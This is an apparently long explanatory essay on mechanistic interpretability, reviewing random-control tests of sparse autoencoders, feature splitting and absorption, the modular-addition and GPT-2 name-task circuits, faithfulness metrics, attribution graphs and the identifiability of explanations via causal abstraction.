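Korznikov and colleagues trained these partly random versions as controls. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They made three kinds of control:

- A frozen decoder keeps the latents' directions at random values, and training can adjust only when the latents are active.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
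- A frozen encoder keeps the weights that determine when a latent responds at random values. Training can adjust the thresholds and the directions.

If the usual tests measure how well an autoencoder has learned the network's features, fully trained autoencoders should do much better than controls that were not fully trained. In the automated interpretability test, a language model described a latent from texts that activated it strongly. Another copy of the model then used the description to separate 50 texts that activated the latent from 50 random texts that did not. The best control scored 0.87 on average, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90.

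In the probing test, the researchers picked the single latent that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified new texts. In the causal editing test, they replaced some of the latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit would make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents per token.

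| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, use the best control for each test, but no single control did that well on both. The editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first part completely and pass the second completely, scoring about 0.5. The frozen decoder's editing score of 0.55 is close to that, while the trained version's 0.72 is well above it. At layer 19, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish any of them from no edit.

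Of the controls, the soft-frozen decoder most weakens the evidence from editing, but it is also the least random. Its training keeps each latent at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within this range of any latent is less than $10^{-315}$, so the latents almost certainly cannot match such a feature closely. They can still move partway toward it. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $t$ is a true feature perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to $0.8r + 0.6t$, which has a similarity of 0.8 to $r$ and 0.6 to $t$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

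This objection is weaker under a tighter limit. When each latent had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, it could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 to a feature perpendicular to that direction. The editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64, so much of the performance remains when the directions can learn very little. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the good probing results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance. The editing test also uses training to select which latents to exchange, so a useful combination can score well even if no single latent has the right meaning.

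Korznikov and colleagues made 30 statistical comparisons for each measure, across two models, three layers and several designs. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

They rightly describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A score of 0.7 can't show that a dictionary is meaningful if a partly random one scores nearly as high. But the evidence for the Arabic latent came from checking when it was active and what changed when the researchers removed it, not from an average score. The controls make it much less safe to infer from a few such cases and a good average that most of the dictionary is equally meaningful.

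### Readable latents from an untrained network

Another control trains the autoencoder as usual but randomises the network it describes, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained autoencoders on the models' activations. A language model then described the latents and used its descriptions to judge which tokens would activate them.

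In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. Accuracy fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, so the test doesn't accept every description. A random network still receives real text and turns each word into numbers consistently, so a latent can be active on one word. Such a latent is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing.

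Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens, and here trained and random networks differed. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as it would if latents there represented more abstract properties. In random networks the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The descriptions of latents could be true in both cases, but only the trained networks showed signs of representing more than the words in the input.

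Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, and they could not find sensible interpretations for the rest. They concluded that the trained network had a richer structure than the text alone would produce. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found relatively low scores for small random networks and a narrower gap between random and trained networks at larger sizes. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier study of networks trained on chess, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

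According to a comment on the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the automated labelling procedure. If they are right, some of the criticism doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders themselves, but most large dictionaries get their labels from procedures of this type.

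### One network, several dictionaries

Training an autoencoder starts from random values, so repeating it with a different random seed may produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose reported this in 2025 for sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, and Korznikov and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that the method is fragile. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates how likely each latent is to reappear in another run. In one layer of GPT-2, 44% to 53% of the latents, depending on dictionary size, were neither reliably present nor reliably absent.

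An autoencoder's latents can change between runs while still belonging to a subspace that recurs, as the title of that work suggests. For example, one run might span a plane with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another might span the same plane with two directions rotated by 45 degrees. But if the network stores separate variables along particular directions in that plane, at least one run has failed to identify them.

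Results also depend on dictionary size. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The San Francisco latent in Claude's smallest dictionary split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that an unlimited dictionary would reveal a definite set of true features, which smaller dictionaries summarize.

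In 2025, Leask and colleagues argued instead that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis, meaning units that correctly divide up the network whatever the method's settings. Splitting is harmless when the question is whether Claude represents San Francisco at all, but it is a problem for anyone trying to list the variables in a computation, because the list changes with a setting that has nothing to do with the network.

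A larger dictionary doesn't always divide a concept cleanly either. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for birds and one for penguins, with perpendicular directions of length 1. If a text about penguins activates both with a value of 1, the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. Training can lower this penalty by adding the bird direction to the penguin latent and leaving the bird latent inactive. The combined direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$ with no loss of accuracy. The latent labelled "birds" would then respond to sparrows and eagles but not to penguins.

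Chanin and colleagues call this problem feature absorption. It is hard to notice because every text that activates the bird latent is about birds, but someone using that latent to find texts about birds would miss the ones about penguins. Similarly, the Arabic latent was inactive in several examples on the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", while another latent for Arabic script was active there. This could be absorption or ordinary splitting, but either way the Arabic latent alone did not detect all Arabic text.

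### Harder tests for a dictionary

Researchers have responded to these problems partly by looking for measures that random controls fail, such as reconstruction. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), trained autoencoders reconstructed activations better than those with random decoders, and with fewer active latents, in every setting, including a vision model. Training the directions therefore achieves something, but the artificial data showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still learn the wrong features.

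Stability across seeds separates trained networks from random ones more clearly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and found that descriptions of the latents scored highly even when the network was random, but those latents did not reappear from one seed to the next. Researchers could therefore discard unstable latents before interpreting the rest. They could also use the spread of a latent's activity over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured, to help remove latents that only respond to a particular word.

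Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. He repeated the tests with different random seeds, checked whether they could tell better autoencoders from worse ones over the course of training, and compared their scores with the truth on artificial data with 16,384 known features. The autoencoders he tested on the artificial data included a perfect one built from 4,096 of the true directions and others with random or shuffled parts. Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using two of the measures, and that the rest were noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than the field had assumed. Improvements in autoencoder design are hard to confirm with such measures.

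Defenders also have evidence that does not depend on SAEBench. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fereidouni and colleagues, which found that latents are more likely than neurons to have a single meaning. This supports the original reason for using latents. But the size of the advantage depends on how one judges a neuron, and Cammarata's recent estimates for neurons are far more favourable than the 2023 ratings.

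A stable latent with one clear meaning might still describe a pattern in the text that the network does not use. Dictionaries trained with different seeds learn from the same activations, so agreement between them cannot rule this out. To rule it out, researchers have to predict what will happen when they change the latent within its normal range, then run the network to check. Templeton and colleagues tested latents from a dictionary of millions this way, but only one prompt at a time, such as a prompt that mentions Kobe Bryant and has the answer Sacramento.

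## Can the algorithm inside a trained network be recovered?

Labels for a network's neurons or latents don't explain how the network computes one from another. That explanation would be an algorithm, and recovering one faithfully from an ordinary network would refute the strong claim against post-hoc interpretability. The clearest case is a network that only does addition.

### Addition on a circle

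Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113. A sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, as the hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also began to answer the other pairs almost perfectly.

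From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that they call a frequency. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\phi$ the angle for $b$, it then combines them as in school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi,$$
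$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi.$$

Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For the correct $c$, that happens at every frequency at once.

We can follow the procedure by hand for 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. With $k = 1$, each unit is 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288 degrees. The first identity gives $(-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81$, which is the cosine of 144 degrees, the angle for 2. The scores for the five possible answers, with both weights set to 1, are:

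| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| $k = 2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer modulo 113, but the runner-up would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1. Different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding the scores widens the gap. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

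Part of their evidence is that the formula fits. It explains 95% of the variance in the scores for all pairs and all answers. A good fit could still be a by-product of some other computation, so they also intervened on the network:

- They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.
- They removed single frequencies from the output scores. Removing any of the five caused a significant rise in the loss, and removing any other did no harm.
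- They removed everything except the five frequencies from the scores, and the loss fell by 70%.
- They kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, and the loss halved. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability.

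This explanation is faithful and covers every possible input, though nobody designed the network to be explained. The strong claim is therefore false as a statement about all ordinary networks. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the networks did not learn the general rule without it or a similar measure. But weight decay is a standard technique, and it was not used here to make the networks readable.

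The conditions were also unusually favourable. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what the network had to compute, could run it on every possible input, and could describe what they found in existing mathematical terms. Even so, they say the analysis took significant manual effort.

### Another algorithm for the same sums

A slightly different network may need a different explanation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. The procedure described above, which they call the Clock, relies on attention to multiply cosines and sines from different inputs. When they fixed the attention weights at a constant value, the network learned another procedure, the Pizza.

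The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies on the line from the centre towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies on the same line, on the opposite side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre itself. For one circle, the score is

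$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock's score lacks the first factor, so only the Pizza formula predicts that the score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and found that the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The complete network got every sum right because the circles fail on different pairs of inputs.

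In this case, post-hoc analysis distinguished two networks that give the same answers using different algorithms, which testing their answers alone could not have done. But the Clock, the wrong algorithm, still fitted 75% of the variance. A researcher who had tested only the Clock might have mistaken the remaining 25% for noise.

The known algorithms do not cover all such networks. Zhong and colleagues changed the width of one-layer networks and how freely their attention could vary. By a fairly strict criterion, only 34% of these networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The researchers left a detailed analysis of the other networks to future work.

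*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract procedure. In this procedure, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together single out the right one. The abstract description and the more detailed ones could both be true. The abstract one would show what the networks have in common, but working out which sums a single circle will get wrong requires a more detailed one.

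### Patching GPT-2 small

Language has no formula to check a recovered algorithm against, so Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find the 26 attention heads that help GPT-2 small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In this method, researchers run the model on one of two inputs that differ in the respect under study and record its activations. They then run it on the other input and replace one activation with the recorded value. If the output changes, that activation carries information about the difference between the inputs.

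Wang and colleagues recorded activations from sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is repeated and no answer is correct. They refined the method so that a patch affected only the direct routes from one head to the output or to particular later heads, which let them work backwards from the output. Patching three heads in the last layers greatly reduced the correct name's lead over the other name. To see what these heads do, they calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

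They then looked for earlier heads that determine where these three attend, and for the heads that provide input to those earlier heads. Surprisingly, the signal that steers attention away from "John" consists partly of the name, but more of the position where the name first occurred.

The account also helped to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a second mention of Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another "John" instead did not increase the error rate. But excluding every repeated name would leave no answer, so the account does not explain how the model still favored the right name in about 77% of cases.

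### What the faithfulness score measures

In the full model, the correct name scored 3.56 higher than the other name on average. When Wang and colleagues kept the circuit and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the lead fell to 3.10, or 87% of the original. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness score.

They used averages because later parts of the network may depend on a head's usual output, so setting it to zero could do damage unrelated to the task. Averaging over the sentences with three names removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it writes a name.

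Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices. Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Cutting individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. A score above 100% means the reduced network favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value is part of the definition of the task, so a circuit can be the best one only for a set of prompts combined with a particular replacement value.

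An average can also hide disagreement on single sentences. Suppose the correct name leads by 4 in one sentence and by 1 in another in the full network, while the circuit gives leads of 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% even though it doesn't match the network on either sentence. Averaging the percentages for each sentence, 75% and 200%, gives a score of 137.5% instead. Miller and colleagues found that the order of averaging changed the real circuit's score, and that its scores on individual sentences varied widely.

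Wang and colleagues had warned against relying on faithfulness alone. A smaller circuit, missing several heads from their final one, came within 0.1 of the model's average lead, closer than the final circuit did. They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the results. The two performed similarly when random sets of heads were removed. But a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead, so parts of the model outside the circuit were evidently contributing to the task too.

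### The mistakes that the circuit leaves out

A better test of an explanation may be whether it accounts for the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 sentences of the same type, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of them. When the other heads' outputs were replaced with averages, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors. On the other errors, the circuit chose the right name, so it can't explain why the model failed. Its faithfulness score, by a slightly different formula, was still 0.956 out of 1.

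Circuits found by automatic methods had the same fault. Under the same conditions, the circuit from the best method tested reproduced 41.7% of the model's errors, even though the method's search was designed to match the model's whole output, including its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then used a search to find what was missing. It added heads at particular positions, making 63 additions, and they tested the result on 26,000 new sentences. The share of errors reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so most of the gain came from choosing the right heads.

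Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. The researchers took the sentences whose errors the larger circuit newly reproduced and replaced what these heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of 137 cases. So whether John gives away a bone or a snack can affect which name the model writes, even though the rule of dropping the repeated name does not depend on the object.

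This damages the claim that the 26 heads explain the behaviour, but it also supports post-hoc work, because researchers found the gap with the same kind of intervention that had produced the circuit, and they filled much of it. The fuller explanation is less readable, however. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measured this trade-off on the same task. In a normally trained model, reaching 85% faithfulness took 1,000 connections, 90% took 4,000, and 95% took 16,000.

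### When an intervention misleads

Networks can compensate for the loss of a part. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads that copy the correct name to the output, and the name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads that do not normally copy the name had begun to do so. The researchers identified eight of these, called them backup heads, and suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

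Someone who had tried only the knockout would have concluded that the three heads hardly matter. As with the spam filter that looks for two suspicious words, removing a part shows whether the output needs it, not whether the part was producing the output. Patching the direct route from each head to the output avoided this mistake because the other heads could not respond to the change.

Removing a head can do less damage than expected even when the rest of the network repairs nothing. Suppose one head adds 3 to the correct name's lead, and a later head always subtracts a third of what earlier heads have added, leaving a lead of 2. If we remove the first head, the later one has nothing to subtract from, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 3. The later head is following the same rule as before, although the network seems to have repaired a third of the damage. GPT-2 small does contain heads that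 lower the scores of the names they attend to.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines such counterweights. One test alters two of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small by graded amounts and checks whether the responses of other heads in the circuit follow a predicted rule. Counterweights alone would not explain heads that start to copy names only after others are removed, so both effects may occur.

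Researchers often want to patch only one direction in a layer's activations, such as a probe's direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can also create an illusion, in which the patch produces an effect by a route that the network never uses. For example, a layer might have two activations. The first is 1 when the correct name is Mary and −1 when it is John, but no later part of the network reads it. The second could change the output, but it is 0 on all ordinary sentences. The activations are therefore $(1, 0)$ for Mary and $(-1, 0)$ for John.

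Patching the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ from the Mary sentence into the John sentence changes the John sentence's value along the diagonal to Mary's. This adds 1 to both activations and gives $(0, 1)$. Because the second activation is now 1, the output changes. The experiment appears to show that the network stores the name along the diagonal, but the diagonal combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Patching either activation alone would not have changed the output.

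Replacing both activations together would also have correctly given $(1, 0)$ and no change. The illusion is therefore a bigger problem for claims about directions than for claims about whole heads, like those in the GPT-2 circuit. Makelov and colleagues expect suitable dormant directions to be common in high-dimensional spaces. Researchers can guard against them by checking whether the patched activations stay within their usual range, which is Guide Labs' validity condition.

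### Tracing steps through a replacement model

Attention heads are large units, and a circuit made of them leaves out the MLPs or treats each as a single block. A transcoder is meant to open the MLPs up. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but where an autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder receives the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i.$$

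The latents have values $f_i$, which depend on learned weights $e_i$, and directions $d_i$, as in a sparse autoencoder. Substituting transcoders for all the MLPs gives a replacement model that researchers can follow step by step from latent to latent. *DifFRACT* (2026) explains that the link between two latents on a path through MLPs alone is the same for every input, because it depends only on the direction the first latent writes and the weights with which the second reads.

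The imitation is imperfect, and small errors would accumulate from layer to layer. For each prompt, researchers therefore add an error term to every transcoder, equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calls the result a local replacement model. It behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt. Researchers also hold the attention weights at the values they had in the original run. The contribution of an earlier latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ is then

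$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(e_t^{\top} J\, d_s),$$

where $a_s$ is the value of latent $s$ and $J$ describes how the fixed parts of the network carry its direction forward. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes, these contributions add up exactly to the later latent's input. If a latent that promotes "Austin" receives 3.0 from a latent for Texas, 0.8 from one for capitals and 0.4 from error terms, for instance, its total input is 4.2. A diagram of all these contributions for one prompt is an attribution graph.

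Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 and applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, latents for Dallas led to latents for Texas, which, together with latents for capitals, led to "Austin". This suggests that the model combined separate facts rather than recalling a memorised answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California in the original model, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

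The intervention is evidence that the original model uses an intermediate step for the state, because changing that model produced the predicted answer. A local replacement model matches the original's output on its prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence for the steps in the graph. Rudin's objection to imitations applies here, since the transcoders might reach the same output differently from the original.

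Most examples are less clear. Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that reading a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Some of the failures come from what the graphs leave out. An error term shows that something contributed to the output but not what it was, so the explanation has gaps wherever much of the influence passes through error terms. The graphs also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can show that a head moved information from one word to another, but not why it attended to the first word.

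In the GPT-2 circuit, a graph with fixed attention would leave out most of the explanation. It would show "Mary" passing from the sentence to the output, but not how the earlier heads had excluded "John", which is the step that solves the task.

### Larger models

The best explanations of larger models cover a smaller share of the possible inputs. The account of modular addition applies to all 12,769 possible inputs, Wang and colleagues' account applies to sentences from 15 templates, and an attribution graph applies to one prompt. Researchers can compare graphs for many prompts and look for steps that recur, but any general rule they infer is a further hypothesis that needs its own tests.

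The graphs are large even for one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential latents, then removes the less important of these for display. The paper looks for models that prepare for a later word without writing out a plan, and concludes that this ability appears as models grow. If so, larger models contain new kinds of computation as well as more of the old ones. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that accepts images and text, but still depends on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

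Automatic methods could save this labour, but their results so far are uneven. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested a fast method called EAP on seven variants of the name task in GPT-2, keeping 5% of the connections. Even on the variant used to find it, no circuit scored above 0.40 for faithfulness, and several scored below zero. A score of 1 would normally mean a full match with the model. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit of sparse-autoencoder latents for one type of sentence in a Gemma model scored only 0.07, though the score slowly approached 1 as the circuit grew.

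Zhang and colleagues got somewhat better results for larger models than for GPT-2. They tested circuits for multiple-choice science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 65 times as many weights as GPT-2 small. A circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Models tend to make errors on close decisions, which any small change can reverse. The circuit reproduced only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors, so its weakness on this task was with close decisions in general, not with errors in particular. On the name task, a gap between errors and correct answers remained after the same adjustment.

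## Could a correct explanation be singled out and computed?

Many of the failures described so far may be failures of current tools. A more thorough search, for example, found heads that the first account of GPT-2 small had left out. But even with much better tools, the evidence might fit several explanations equally well, or the correct explanation might take too long to find.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the possible observations and the stated assumptions. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if only one candidate passes all the tests, ignoring trivial differences such as the order of the neurons in a list.

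### Four units and two accounts

A hypothetical network computes whether exactly one of two switches is on. It has four internal units, O, B, F and S, each with the value 0 or 1, and it outputs "yes" when the score O − B + F + S is at least 1.

| Switches | O: at least one on | B: both on | F: only the first on | S: only the second on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
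| off, on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| on, off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| on, on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test a circuit, we can set every unit outside it to zero and check the answers for all four inputs. Of the 16 possible sets of units, six pass, but four of these contain units we could still remove. The other two, O with B and F with S, share no units and describe different procedures. One checks that at least one switch is on but not both, and the other checks separately whether each switch is on alone. They are the same size, so a preference for small circuits does not help us choose between them.

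A different intervention does help. Suppose we turn on only the first switch, but give O and B the values they have when both switches are on. O and B now cancel out, so the answer would change to "no" if they alone produced it. It stays "yes" because F is still 1. The account based on F and S fails the corresponding test, because O keeps the answer at "yes". The correct account is that the network computes the answer twice, and either pair of units is enough for a "yes".

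We can also describe what O and B do together in more than one way. One possible rule is that the network answers "yes" when O is on and B is off. Another is that it answers "yes" whenever O and B differ. These rules give different answers only if B is on while O is off, which no input can cause, because B turns on only when both switches are on, and O turns on when at least one is. If we forced the units into that state with F and S at zero, the score would be −1 and the answer "no", which supports the first rule. But this test would violate Guide Labs' condition of validity, because the network never produces that combination itself. A researcher who accepts only combinations that the network produces therefore cannot tell the rules apart.

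### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) also searched exhaustively for explanations, but in small networks that had learned from examples to compute logical functions, including the "exactly one" function above, usually called XOR. They used two common research strategies, one that finds a circuit and then interprets it, and another that starts with an algorithm and looks for activations that carry it out.

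Neither strategy produced a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in different places. Larger networks had more valid explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by Méloux and colleagues, adds that many incompatible circuits remained after they had selected for faithfulness and small size.

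XOR has only four possible inputs, so they rule out few candidate explanations. A language model handles vastly more inputs, which should rule out more explanations, but it also has vastly more parts from which to build them. Nobody can run the exhaustive search on a large model to see which effect is stronger. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can already obtain several distinct circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they analyse it.

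### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers who start with an algorithm need to define what it means for a network to carry it out. The usual definition is causal abstraction, which requires that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a common foundation for activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers usually look for an approximate match in large models.

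In the sentence about Mary and John, John is the giver. A simple algorithm might have one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and answer with the other name. Here the giver is named second, so the algorithm answers "Mary". If we replace the variable's value with its value from a sentence in which the giver is named first, the algorithm answers "John" instead. If the network carries out this algorithm, replacing the corresponding part of its activations should also change its answer to "John".

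That part need not be a neuron or a group of neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, $\phi$, to look for it. The map rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, one part of which, $V$, stands for the variable. It must be reversible. If $h$ is the activation for the original sentence and $h'$ the activation for the other one, the altered activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\phi(h')_V,\; \phi(h)_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

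The network then continues its computation from $h_{\text{new}}$. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these exchanges in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Researchers normally train the map to make this accuracy high, then measure it on held-out exchanges.

Most researchers restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend or rearrange them. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task, under four further assumptions:

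- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts.
- Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation must lead to each possible answer.
- The network must have enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The result is less surprising given how much an unrestricted map can do. Suppose four inputs give a unit the values 0.13, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.92. Each value identifies its input, so a map can translate 0.58 and 0.71 as "exactly one switch is on" and the others as "not exactly one", whatever the network does with those numbers. After an exchange, the map can supply an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the match comes from the map. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the proof does not show that anyone could learn such a map from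 limited data.

But the researchers were able to learn some quite powerful maps. They tested the algorithm for the two names on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, the accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights. The two smallest models could not do the task after full training either, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, and a non-linear map removed the difference.

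The learned maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Testing a map on a different kind of input can therefore expose memorisation that an ordinary test misses. A map that passes could still fail on untested inputs. A comment on the forum post *small foundational puzzle for causal theories* points out that if an algorithm matches one model on a set of inputs, another model can behave identically on that set but not match the algorithm beyond it.

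### When a restriction is justified

The proof fails if the map is restricted to linear functions, and in practice this restriction makes the test much more informative. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most powerful non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model represents the variable linearly, but that they cannot justify the inference formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so the map may have been computing part of the answer.

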